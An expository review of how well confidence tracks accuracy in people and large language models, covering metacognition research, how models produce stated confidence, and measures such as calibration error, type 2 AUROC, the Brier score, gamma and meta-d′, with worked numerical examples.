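# How well confidence tracks accuracy in large language models and in people

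## Confidence judgements in people and in language models

A confidence judgement is an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be correct. Suppose someone asks a person and a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, which lake is the largest in Japan. Both correctly answer Lake Biwa. The questioner then asks how sure each is, from 0 to 100%. The person says 70%, and the model writes 95%.

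This one exchange is not enough to tell whether the model or the person gave the better confidence figure. The model's figure was closer to certainty and the answer was right, but a respondent who writes 95% after every answer, right or wrong, would have given the same figure. The person's 70% was not a mistake either, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right can turn out to be right. To find out whether the figures carry any information, we need a long run of questions, with an answer and a confidence figure for each.

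Psychologists treat confidence judgements as part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking or performance and acting on the result. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, give the example of a student preparing for an exam. Besides reading and memorising, which are ordinary cognition, the student has to judge whether they have learned a chapter (monitoring) and decide whether to read it again (control). A student who monitors badly stops too early. The term is used more loosely for language models, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition. Some researchers apply it to any model that reviews and revises its output, others to a model's evaluation of its own competence from its internal representations. Experiments on confidence mostly need only one part of metacognition, the judgement of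 whether one's own answer is right.

Researchers call answering the question (naming the lake) the type 1 task, and judging one's answer (saying 70%) the type 2 judgement. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Someone who knows little geography may know exactly which of her answers are guesses, and an expert who is rarely wrong may be unable to tell which of her answers are wrong.

Confidence judgements also differ in timing. The 70% was a retrospective judgement, because the person gave it after answering. A prospective judgement comes before the answer, as when someone says how likely she is to be able to name the lake. Either kind can also cover a whole batch of questions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), people and chatbots guessed what rough sketches depicted. They predicted beforehand how many of 20 sketches they would identify,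 and estimated afterwards how many they had identified. Only the later estimate could draw on the experience of doing the task.

### Early research on confidence

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, studied the feeling of knowing, a prospective judgement in which people sense that they know something they cannot recall. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For the questions they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, these predictions were relatively accurate. Koriat (1995) credits these studies with prompting much of the later experimental work on the feeling of knowing.

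*Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) reports how well people could predict which answers they would recognise among questions they had missed. In the study, 32 undergraduates answered general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. They then looked at the missed questions three at a time and picked the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, which produced a ranking from strongest to weakest feeling of knowing. Finally, they took a four-option multiple-choice test on nine of the missed questions. The study measured the rank correlation between feeling of knowing and recognition with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Gamma averaged 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.43.

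That is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. Some of the shortfall may come from the test rather than the students. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that a student can choose the right option without knowing the answer, either by ruling out the other three or by luck. A score for the accuracy of confidence always depends on both the task and the judge, and much of the later work on measurement is an attempt to separate their effects.

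The wider field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, largely through research on children. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) recalls an observation from the psychologist John Flavell's 1979 paper. Children studied for a while and then said they were ready for a memory test; the older ones were usually right and the younger ones usually wrong. Katyal and Fleming also explain why questionnaires cannot measure this ability well. A person with a good memory and good insight will report a good memory, but so may a person with a poor memory who doesn't notice the lapses. Researchers therefore collect many answers and confidence ratings from each person and compare them item by item.

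For years, researchers usually made that comparison with gamma. But gamma and similar correlations can shift when a person only gets better at the type 1 task, or only gives high ratings more freely. Signal detection theory offered a remedy. Psychologists who studied the perception of faint stimuli already used it to measure how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise, separately from how readily the observer reports a signal. The same method can be applied to confidence ratings, with correct and wrong answers in place of signal and noise. Someone who never claims more than 60% confidence may still rate every correct answer higher than every wrong one, and a good measure should reflect that. Katyal and Fleming note that perception researchers had collected confidence ratings long before this, without regarding them as a way to study metacognition.

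### What people base their confidence on

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people cannot inspect a memory trace directly and must infer its quality from whatever clues they have. On the opposing view, people base their confidence directly on the strength of the trace, and confidence predicts performance because that strength drives both. Koriat set out his theory for judgements of learning, in which people who have just studied an item predict whether they will remember it later, and he sorted the clues into three kinds.

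Intrinsic cues are features of the item that make it look easy or hard. The standard example in Koriat's field is a pair of words to memorise, which looks easier when the words are related. Similarly, a question about a country's largest lake looks easier than one about its fifth largest. Extrinsic cues concern the circumstances, such as how many times or for how long a person has studied a map of Japan. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of doing the task. If "Biwa" springs to mind at once, the speed suggests that the answer is right. Koriat cites work in which mnemonic cues also shape retrospective confidence. People who had seen the answers to general-knowledge questions in advance retrieved them faster and were more confident, possibly because of that speed.

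The best evidence that people infer their confidence from clues, rather than inspecting their memories directly, comes from cases where the clues mislead them. Koriat and Helstrup describe an experiment by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz in which participants answered questions and then predicted whether they would later be able to recall those answers unprompted. The faster an answer had come, the likelier they thought they were to recall it, but they actually recalled the quickly retrieved answers less well. In another experiment, people studied word pairs and predicted their recall for a test on the same day, a day later or a week later. Their predictions were the same for all three delays, while actual recall fell steeply. A separate group, asked only how much other learners would remember after each delay, predicted the decline almost correctly. People evidently know that memories fade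 but do not use that knowledge when a word pair feels fresh.

Such failures are exceptions, and people usually predict their own performance moderately well because the cues are good. But if people rely on cues, a good score may not show self-knowledge, because some cues are as available to an outsider as to the person answering. Koriat cites findings that one participant's judgements of learning moderately predict another participant's recall, presumably because both can see which items are hard. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, compared a person's own feeling of knowing with other people's average feeling of knowing and with the difficulty of each question. Someone who gives low confidence to obscure questions and high confidence to familiar ones will seem to have insight into her own memory, even if she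 has not monitored it. This caution applies even more to a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which questions people find hard.

### How a language model produces an answer and a percentage

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software around the model picks a token, often the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to a token at its place in the text.

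*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out a common method for calculating the probability of an answer of several tokens, which is to multiply the tokens' probabilities, each calculated given everything before it. If the answer consists of the tokens "Lake", "Bi" and "wa", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99, the product is about 0.71. This is the probability of that wording, which is not quite the probability that the answer is right, because it leaves out the probability of equally correct wordings such as "Biwa" or "It is Lake Biwa".

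Token probabilities also depend on how developers have trained the model. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model so that it assigns a high probability to whichever token came next in a vast collection of text. In post-training, they train it further using example dialogues, people's ratings of its replies, or problems whose answers a program can check. The model then answers a question, where before it might have continued the text with more questions. Post-training shifts token probabilities towards the replies that the training rewards, and raters reward other qualities besides truth. In the preprint of their 2025 review, Steyvers and Peters draw on work from 2024 to suggest that models may seldom express uncertainty because raters prefer replies without it.

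The model generates its "95%" in the same way as it generated "Lake Biwa". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adds a message to the conversation after the model has answered: "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." A program then reads the number and discards anything it cannot interpret as a value between 0 and 1. Other methods of obtaining a model's confidence don't use the text of the reply. But a number in the reply is generated text, so it also has a token probability. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses this by having the model finish the phrase "Confidence: " and computing how probable each number from 0 to 100 is as the next token.

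There are therefore three quantities that are easy to confuse. The wording "Lake Biwa" had a probability of 0.71. The model stated a confidence of 95%. The token "95" had its own probability, perhaps 0.4, which does not mean that the model was 40% sure of the lake. The stated 95% does not have to match the 0.71. The model might produce "95" because people often attach that sort of figure to plain facts of geography, in which case the number would hold no information about this particular answer.

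A model might also state a confidence of "95" because of something that happened while it was generating the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signal that drove the decision, which for a language model would be the token probabilities. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision afterwards, and could identify an answer as doubtful even after the model has settled on it. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found that information about confidence builds up just after the answer, before the model states a number, and that it explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. This suggests that stated confidence, at least in this model, is more than a readout of token probabilities.

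The finding is relevant to an argument, reported by Cash and colleagues, about which of Koriat's cues chatbots can use. They can almost certainly use intrinsic cues, since their training text contains plenty of evidence about which questions are hard. Whether they can use extrinsic cues is unclear. According to the argument, they almost certainly cannot use mnemonic cues, because these depend on feelings such as fluency and discomfort. That holds if a mnemonic cue has to be a feeling, but if any trace left by producing the answer counts, Gemma 3 27B may have such a cue. However, the trace might encode only how well the answer suits the question, which another reader could judge equally well.

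### When confidence and accuracy part

Researchers compare confidence with accuracy in three main ways. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the rate of correct answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Metacognitive efficiency is that sensitivity relative to the level that performance on the underlying task (the type 1 task) makes possible. Calibration and sensitivity can move in opposite directions. When Koriat had people study the same list repeatedly, they grew more underconfident, which worsened their calibration, but they became better at telling which items they would recall.

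Suppose a model writes 95% after each of a hundred answers, of which 70 are right. The model is overconfident, and its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One possible explanation is that nothing inside the model distinguishes them either, so it has no usable estimate to report and needs a better estimate of its own reliability. Another is that the token probabilities or some other part of the model's internal state do distinguish them, but the percentage it writes does not reflect this. In that case, the model needs a better way of expressing the estimate it already has.

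Similarly, a witness may sound certain because she feels no doubt or because she is hiding it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, add that apparent overconfidence can even be the best policy, depending on the consequences of different errors. They distinguish uncertainty, which is internal and may go unexpressed, from confidence, which is an explicit judgement. Researchers can sometimes examine both in a language model. Work from 2023 that they review found that token probabilities tracked accuracy more closely than the models' stated confidence did, which suggests that those models had information they did not report. Those models are several generations old, and the result leaves open how much of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from reporting rather than from the underlying estimate.

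## Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration concerns the level of confidence, and metacognitive sensitivity concerns which answers receive more of it. A researcher can compute both from the same set of answers. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
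| 90% | 45 | 6 | 51 | 88.2% |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 25 | 40.0% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70.0% |

The share of correct answers falls as stated confidence falls, which is a sign of sensitivity. It is also somewhat below the stated confidence in every row, which suggests slight overconfidence.

### Expected calibration error

Computer scientists often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). As Steyvers and Peters describe it, the researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

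ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − fₖ|

N is the total number of answers. For bin k, nₖ is the number of answers, aₖ is the share that are correct, and fₖ is the average confidence. With one bin for each row of the table, the gaps between aₖ and fₖ are 0.018, 0.075 and 0.100, so the error is 0.51 × 0.018 + 0.24 × 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.100, or about 0.052. Stated confidence therefore differs from the share of correct answers by about five percentage points on average.

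With only 100 answers, an error that small could arise by chance. A perfectly calibrated person will not get exactly half of their 50%-confidence answers right every time, and because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated person who gave 51, 24 and 25 answers at the three confidence levels would have an average error of about 0.055, slightly more than the error in the table.

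Calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a person gives 50 answers at 50% confidence and 50 at 90%, and gets 70% right at both levels. With a separate bin for each level, the calibration error is 0.20. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero. The same cancellation affects a simpler score that psychologists have often used, mean confidence minus the proportion correct. This score measures overall overconfidence or underconfidence, and can be zero for someone whose confidence is wrong at every level.

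### The chance that a correct answer carries more confidence

A common measure of sensitivity is the type 2 AUROC, the area under a curve constructed later in this section. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means it separates them completely.

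The table contains 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The 45 correct answers at 90% have higher confidence than the 24 wrong answers at 70% or 50%, which accounts for 1,080 pairs. The 15 correct answers at 70% have higher confidence than the 15 wrong answers at 50%, which adds 225. In the other 555 pairs, the two answers have the same confidence, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,305 + 277.5) / 2,100, or about 0.754.

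Now suppose the person gives the same answers but says 99% instead of 90%, 98% instead of 70%, and 97% instead of 50%. The ranking of the answers by confidence has not changed, so all 2,100 comparisons come out as before and the AUROC is still 0.754. But average confidence is now 98%, accuracy is still 70%, and the calibration error has risen to about 0.28. Anyone who takes the stated confidence at face value will be badly misled, but a listener who has kept a record of the person's answers can still use it, because the person is right 88% of the time when they say "99%" and 40% of the time when they say "97%".

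The reverse case is an answerer who reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. The calibration error is zero, but every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The listener learns how often the answerer is right but not which answers are more likely to be wrong. Relabelling cannot help here, because every answer has the same label.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, contrasts a model of this kind with a second imaginary model, which is right 80% of the time and whose confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model has the worse calibration error (0.16), yet Cacioli considers its confidence far more useful because it shows which answers to trust. That is true for a user who can check or discard the doubtful answers, but a user who has to act on every answer without checking would do better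 with the first model, which is right more often.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity in one number. For each answer, the researcher takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

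Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a decomposition, due to Murphy, that shows what goes into the score. Under the names that forecasters commonly use, it is:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − aₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²
- Uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here a is the overall share of correct answers, and the other symbols are as before. Reliability is a calibration error that uses squared gaps, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the rate of correct answers at each confidence level differs from the overall rate, and it is zero if confidence carries no information. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right.

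Fleming and Lau also describe a person who gets 60% of her answers right, with 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. She has complete insight into which answers are wrong, but her confidence in them is far too high. The next table compares her with the earlier cases, with values rounded to three decimal places.

| Answerer | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
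|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/70/50%, 70% correct | 0.052 | 0.754 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| Same answers relabelled 99/98/97% | 0.283 | 0.754 | 0.117 | 0.041 | 0.210 | 0.287 |
| Always 90%, 90% correct | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong, 60% correct | 0.380 | 1.000 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.262 |

Relabelling raises the reliability term but does not change resolution. By Fleming and Lau's formula, the person in the last row already has maximum resolution, because resolution depends on how often she is right at each confidence level, and she is always right at 90% and never right at 80%. Their remark that she could improve her resolution further by using more widely spaced ratings is therefore inconsistent with their formula. Despite her maximum resolution, her Brier score is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% to everything.

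The answerer who always says 90% has the best Brier score in the table, despite having no sensitivity. High accuracy makes the uncertainty term small, which outweighs the lack of resolution. A difference in Brier score between two answerers may therefore come more from how much they know than from how well they judge what they know.

### Constructing the type 2 ROC curve

The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. The curve shows how often an observer detects real signals and reports ones that were not there, as the observer becomes more willing to say "yes". In the type 2 curve, high confidence replaces "yes".

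To construct the type 2 ROC curve, the researcher picks a confidence threshold and treats every answer at or above it as high confidence. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that count as high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. The researcher then lowers the threshold one level at a time and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each level.

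In the original table, a threshold of 90% gives a hit rate of 45/70, or 0.64, and a false alarm rate of 6/30, or 0.20. Lowering it to 70% raises the hit rate to 60/70, or 0.86, and the false alarm rate to 15/30, or 0.50. At 50%, every answer counts as high confidence and both rates are 1. The curve starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.20, 0.64) and (0.50, 0.86), and ends at (1, 1). If straight lines join the points, the areas under the three segments are 0.064, 0.225 and 0.464, which add up to 0.754, the same value that comparing pairs gives.

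Each point also corresponds to a policy for accepting answers. A user who accepts only answers given with 90% confidence keeps 64% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, both rates would rise together along the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. The area does not depend on how the confidence levels are labeled, but it tends to be larger when the questions are easier for the answerer, which complicates comparisons between answerers of different accuracy.

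### Why gamma lost favour

Gamma, the rank correlation used in the early studies of the feeling of knowing, is calculated from the same pairs. It is the difference between the number of pairs in which the correct answer has more confidence and the number in which the wrong answer does, divided by the sum of those two numbers. Pairs with equal confidence are left out. In the table the two numbers are 1,305 and 240, so gamma is 1,065 / 1,545, or 0.69.

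Relabelling the levels as 99%, 98% and 97% would not change gamma, since it too depends only on order. But gamma can change with where a person draws the boundaries between ratings. Suppose the person in the table may say only "sure" or "unsure". A cautious person might say "sure" for the 51 answers that had 90%, and a bolder one for the 75 answers that had 90% or 70%. Both give the same answers and have the same underlying sense of which ones are doubtful, but gamma is 0.76 for the cautious person and 0.71 for the bolder one. The ordinary correlation between being sure and being right, which psychologists call phi, is also higher for the cautious person, at 0.41 compared with 0.38.

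These differences are small, but they don't reflect insight. Fleming and Lau cite extensive simulations by Masson and Rotello in which gamma shifted with the tendency to give higher or lower ratings. A researcher comparing patients with healthy volunteers could mistake a difference in this tendency for a difference in metacognitive sensitivity. An intermediate remedy, type 2 d′, assumed that the signals behind correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Galvin and colleagues showed that if this assumption holds for the type 1 task, it fails for confidence.

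On a type 2 ROC plot, the cautious person and the bold one are two points on the same curve, which is why Fleming and Lau describe the area under it as free of bias. In practice, this holds only if there are enough confidence levels to trace the curve. If the curve were drawn with straight lines through a single point, the estimated area would be 0.72 for the cautious person and 0.68 for the bold one, so it would shift much as gamma does. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who rates every answer as low confidence out of shyness. Because her ratings never vary, no statistic can recover her insight from them.

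### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect in people

People's confidence usually gives some indication of whether they are right, but it is usually too high. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that in earlier research, people were typically right about 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on these answers. Accuracy rose with confidence, which shows some sensitivity, but it rose more slowly than confidence did.

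How overconfident people are depends on how hard the questions are. Much of the evidence comes from questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Participants pick one and rate their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

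In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed later studies of this kind and found the same pattern. A line through 95 sets of results with ordinary general-knowledge questions implied that confidence would exceed accuracy by 20 percentage points when people got half the questions right, and fall 17 points short when they got them all right. Juslin and colleagues argued that much of this pattern would appear even if people judged their answers without any systematic bias, so it need not mean that people fail to notice how hard a test is.

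Part of the problem is that the confidence scale is bounded. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who gets every question right cannot be overconfident, and a person who gets half of them right cannot be underconfident. If people make random errors when turning a feeling into a number, someone who is certain may report 95% but cannot report 105%. Such errors therefore lower average confidence on very easy questions and raise it on very hard ones.

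Another part of the hard-easy effect arises because researchers use the proportion correct twice. They subtract it from mean confidence to calculate overconfidence, then plot overconfidence against it. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups whose true accuracy and confidence are both 75%. By chance, two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The first two now seem underconfident by five points and the other two overconfident by five. This looks like a perfect hard-easy effect, although none of the groups is biased.

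Erev, Wallsten and Budescu had made a related argument in 1994. Stated confidence contains random error, and some answers are at 95% only because the error pushed them up. Fewer than 95% of the answers at that level will be right, so sorting answers by confidence makes people look overconfident at the top of the scale. The same error makes people underestimate their own scores when the scores are high.

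### The choice of questions and the replies

Researchers also disagreed about the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested in 1991 that general-knowledge tests contain too many questions on which sensible reasoning fails. For example, someone who reasons from New York's colder winters will wrongly answer that it is farther north than Rome. If researchers instead draw questions at random from a defined set, such as pairs of German cities with more than 100,000 people, sensible reasoning should succeed about as often as people expect.

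Griffin and Tversky replied that the randomly drawn city questions were easier. In the 1991 study, people got 72% of them right and only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain why overconfidence disappeared on the city questions. Keren added in 1997 that several studies had found overconfidence even with carefully randomised questions, and that the evidence was enough to reject the idea that overconfidence was entirely a statistical artefact.

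Juslin and colleagues responded with their review, which compared the 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from random samples. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% for selected questions and 72% for random samples, so overconfidence averaged 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random samples. Among hard sets matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random samples. How questions are selected therefore matters even at equal difficulty, contrary to Griffin and Tversky's explanation. But the 5 points of overconfidence in the hard random samples were reliably above zero, and Juslin and colleagues have to attribute them to the statistical effects.

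To see how much those effects could explain, they corrected 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all with random samples. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the proportion correct. It fell by 4.1 points after they corrected for the ends of the scale, and by 4.2 points when they instead used a method from Klayman and colleagues, which measures difficulty with some questions and overconfidence with others. With both corrections it fell by only 2 points, which did not differ significantly from zero.

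This does not quite prove that the effect is an artefact. The confidence interval around the last figure included a fall of 4.7 points, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. They also limit their conclusion to two-option general knowledge questions. Among studies of such questions, they found none that combined randomly drawn questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky's demonstrations used topics on which people got 68%, 51% and 49% of answers right. At those levels of accuracy, the artefacts alone would make people look overconfident.

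Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), took the argument further with a short proof. If d is the proportion correct on a test and f is mean confidence, the hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between d and overconfidence across tests:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

This is negative whenever accuracy varies more from test to test than confidence does, as it nearly always does. Suppose a judge says 80% for every question on a series of ten-question tests and has exactly an 80% chance of getting each one right. On some tests she will get seven right and look overconfident, and on others she will get nine right and look underconfident. A participant who clicks through the experiment without reading the questions will also show the effect. Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to tell good judges from bad ones.

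The proof concerns the direction of the effect more than its size. If tests contain thousands of questions and really differ in difficulty, luck has little influence on the scores, so a well-calibrated judge should show almost no effect. If overconfidence still fell steeply from hard tests to easy ones, something else would have to explain it.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that many apparent contradictions in research on overconfidence came from using that one word for three different errors. Overestimation means believing that one did better than one did, like a student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means overrating one's performance relative to other people's, like a student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision means being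 too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers often test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, for example, the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

Asking for confidence in each answer, as in the table of 100 answers, cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because a person who is too sure that she answered a question correctly both overrates her performance and is too certain of the fact. Yet about 74% of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted used this method. Measured overconfidence can also depend on whether a researcher asks about single questions or the whole test. Merkle notes that in the experiments of Gigerenzer and colleagues, people were too confident in their individual answers but fairly accurate when they guessed how many questions they had got right.

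Overestimation and overplacement tend to go in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people having imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8. She senses that she did well, but because that impression could be wrong, she raises her estimate of her own score only to 7. She knows less about how her classmates did, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, perhaps 6. She has underestimated her own score and wrongly concluded that she beat the others. If everyone had got 2, she might have guessed 3 for herself and 4 for them, overestimating her own score and wrongly concluding that she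 did worse than the others.

This can happen without vanity or any other bias, as Moore and Healy show with a model in which people weigh their expectations and impressions correctly. Overprecision is more persistent. Its size varies with how researchers ask the question, but in the studies Moore and Healy review, changing the question did not produce underprecision. Overestimation does not seem to be a fixed trait. Li (2024) reports in a poster that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks such as forecasting baseball games and guessing people's weights. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers elicit it.

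### Correlations across questions, across people and within one person

Confidence can correlate with accuracy in several senses, and the correlations can differ. Across questions, a researcher can correlate the average confidence on each question with the share of people who got it right. This shows whether people as a group recognise which questions are hard. The correlation can be high even if nobody has any special insight into their own memory, and it can be negative if the test contains many questions like the one about New York and Rome, which most people answer wrongly but fairly confidently.

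A correlation across people shows whether those with higher average confidence also get more answers right. Some people report higher confidence than others regardless of accuracy, which can hide or reverse the correlation. For example, an expert might only give confidence ratings of 60%, 50% and 40%, while a beginner gives 99%, 98% and 97%. Each may give higher ratings to correct answers than to wrong ones, but the beginner is more confident on average and less accurate. A single self-rating for a whole test is even harder to interpret. Kruger and Dunning found that the worst performers on several tests showed the largest gap between their score and their rating of it. Fleming and Lau point out that such a gap could come from being reluctant to admit a poor performance or from being unaware of it.

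Metacognitive sensitivity is how closely confidence tracks accuracy across one person's own answers. It is also imperfect in people. Noise in the ratings could explain some of the imperfection, but Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that part of the inaccuracy in individuals' feeling of knowing had other causes. Sensitivity is easiest to interpret when the questions are about equally difficult, as Fleming and Lau assume in most of their discussion, because differences in confidence then have to come from within the person.

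Pooled answers from several people can show sensitivity that none of those people has. Suppose one person answers 100 questions, says 80% every time and gets 80 right, while another says 50% every time and gets 50 right. Each has an AUROC of 0.5. If a researcher pools all 200 answers, the AUROC is 0.66, because correct answers are more likely than incorrect ones to have come from the more accurate person, who is also more confident. The same thing happens when researchers pool answers from several language models, so they have to compute the AUROC separately for each person or model before averaging.

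## Metacognitive efficiency: correcting for task performance

Performance on the type 1 task limits metacognitive sensitivity, as Fleming and Lau show with an extreme case. Suppose a person has to say whether a patch of stripes tilts left or right, but the patch is so faint that she can only guess. She will be right about half the time. Nothing in her experience distinguishes her correct guesses from her wrong ones, so her confidence cannot distinguish them either, and her type 2 AUROC will be about 0.5 however good she is at judging her own answers.

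The highest possible AUROC rises as the task gets easier, because fewer answers are guesses. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an ideal judge of her own answers has an AUROC of 0.66 if she gets 69% right and 0.80 if she gets 84% right. Suppose one person gets 69% right and has an AUROC of 0.66, and another gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.72. The second person has the higher AUROC only because she is better at the task. She is the worse judge of her answers relative to what her performance makes possible, and measures of metacognitive efficiency are meant to capture this.

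### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory assumes that each look at a patch gives the observer some internal evidence, which we can picture as a point on a line from "left" to "right". Perception is noisy, so the same patch produces different evidence from one look to the next. The evidence from left-tilted patches follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the evidence from right-tilted patches follows another of the same width, centred further to the right. The curves overlap, so the observer sometimes mistakes one tilt for the other.

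The observer answers "right" whenever the evidence lies beyond a cut-off called the criterion, or c, which she can move at will. For example, if a correct "right" earns more money than a correct "left", she can earn more by moving the criterion so that she says "right" more often. Moving the criterion does not change how well she can tell the two tilts apart, which depends on d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

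To estimate d′ and c, a researcher counts how often the observer says "right". The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patches that she calls "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patches that she calls "right". Unlike the type 2 rates of the same names, these rates do not involve confidence. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

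The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.80) is 0.84. If the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.30, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. The criterion is about −0.16, which means the observer slightly prefers to answer "right". If left and right tilts are equally common, she answers correctly 75% of the time.

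In the same model, the observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion, c. If she uses four confidence levels, she has three more cut-offs on each side of c. Galvin and colleagues showed that d′ and c together determine the type 2 ROC curve of an ideal observer, one who bases her confidence on the same evidence as her answer.

### How meta-d′ is fitted

In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau published a method that reverses this relationship. It starts from the confidence ratings and finds the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them, called meta-d′. Because meta-d′ has the same units as d′, a researcher can divide it by d′ to get the M-ratio. If the observer above, whose d′ is 1.37, has a meta-d′ of 1.09, her M-ratio is 1.09 / 1.37, or 0.80. Fleming and Lau would say that 20% of the evidence available for her answers is lost when she judges them.

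Fleming (2017) explains the fitting procedure in *HMeta-d* using an example with three confidence levels. Of 186 stimuli of one type, the observer classifies 100 correctly with high confidence, 50 with medium and 20 with low. She misclassifies 10 with low confidence, 5 with medium and 1 with high. Another six counts describe her responses to the other type. The program first calculates d′ (about 2.5 in this example) and the criterion c from her answers. It then holds the criterion fixed and tries many values of meta-d′ and the confidence cut-offs. For each combination, the theory gives the probability of each confidence level after each stimulus and response. The program selects the combination that makes the observed ratings most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

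Fleming also simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to the evidence behind its confidence but not to the evidence behind its answers. The fitted d′ stayed at 2, while the M-ratio dropped to about 0.64. Meta-d′ can therefore detect a loss that affects only confidence, but it cannot identify the cause. Fleming and Lau point out that the M-ratio also falls if the observer's confidence cut-offs drift between trials.

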